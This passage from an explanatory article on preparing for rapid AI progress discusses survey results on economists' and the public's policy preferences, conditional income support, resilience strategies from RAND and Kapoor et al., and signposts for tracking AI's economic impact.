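Karger and colleagues also asked respondents which policies they favoured. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, 37.4% a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee. The public supported retraining and the broader measures, including basic income and guaranteed jobs.

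The economists' preferences fit their forecasts. Retraining is useful as long as there are jobs to retrain for, and even under rapid progress the economists expected more than half of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050. Some evidence also suggests that helping displaced workers is effective. Karger and colleagues cite research by Hyman, Kovak and Leive on a US programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. The programme shortened unemployment by more than a quarter of a year on average and raised total earnings by over $18,000.

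That evidence comes from workers who could move to other industries. If AI surpasses people at most tasks, workers will have fewer industries to move to. Karger and colleagues note that slow and uneven adoption may call for targeted help, while rapid and broad automation may require changes to tax and redistribution on a scale with no peacetime precedent. So someone could oppose a basic income today but want one if AI progress is rapid, and the headline support figures don't separate these views.

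The survey's policy predictions are more useful for this purpose. Respondents predicted how six policies would affect economic output and the share of adults in the labour force, both overall and assuming rapid progress. A planner preparing for rapid progress should give more weight to the predictions that assume it. If retraining raised participation by one percentage point overall but hardly at all under rapid progress, it would be a poor way to prepare for that scenario, even if many economists supported it.

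A government could combine the two kinds of policy by paying for retraining now and passing a law that starts broader income support if employment falls below a set level. The employment figure should exclude older people, because economists already expect an ageing population to reduce participation in the workforce. This plan costs less than an immediate basic income if progress is slow, and the government would not have to write the law during a crisis.

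### Measures that help in several futures

Planning is easier when a measure is useful whatever happens. Suppose the $15 million preparation also brings $10 million in benefits when progress is not rapid. It then pays on average if 100*p* + 10(1 – *p*) is more than 15, so the threshold falls from 15% to 5.6%. The economists' 14% and the LEAP experts' 23% are both above this threshold, so a planner using either forecast would choose to prepare.

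Because leading experts disagree about the speed of AI progress, *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) recommends making resilience the main goal of policy, meaning the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. For example, backup systems for hospitals help against cyberattacks by people today and would help against attacks by more capable AI later.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also want resilience to become central, within a broad set of defences that includes work on making AI systems behave as intended. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. They therefore combine defences against AI's risks with reforms that would help society benefit from it.

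In one of their examples, Kapoor and colleagues ask how to make clinical trials faster and more efficient. If AI finds promising drugs much faster, trials will limit how quickly patients benefit, which many sceptics treat as a reason to expect little from AI. Reforming trials would help most if AI progress were rapid, because there would be many more drugs to test, but it would also help patients if progress stalled now.

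They also plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers AI agents produced. A paper that convinced similar reviewers would be a useful signpost because it would show progress on work that computers can't easily check.

Resilience and reform have limits as preparation for rapid progress. A measure that helps a little in every scenario may be far too small for the worst one, and some of the most serious risks need specific defences that would be of little use if progress were slow. Institutions also reform slowly. Kapoor and colleagues expect the same slowness to hold back AI's effects, which would give governments time, but governments would have much less time if AI-run companies quickly displaced existing ones. A plan that relies on gradual reform therefore also needs a signpost for that displacement, such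 as a rising share of sales going to new firms with very few employees.
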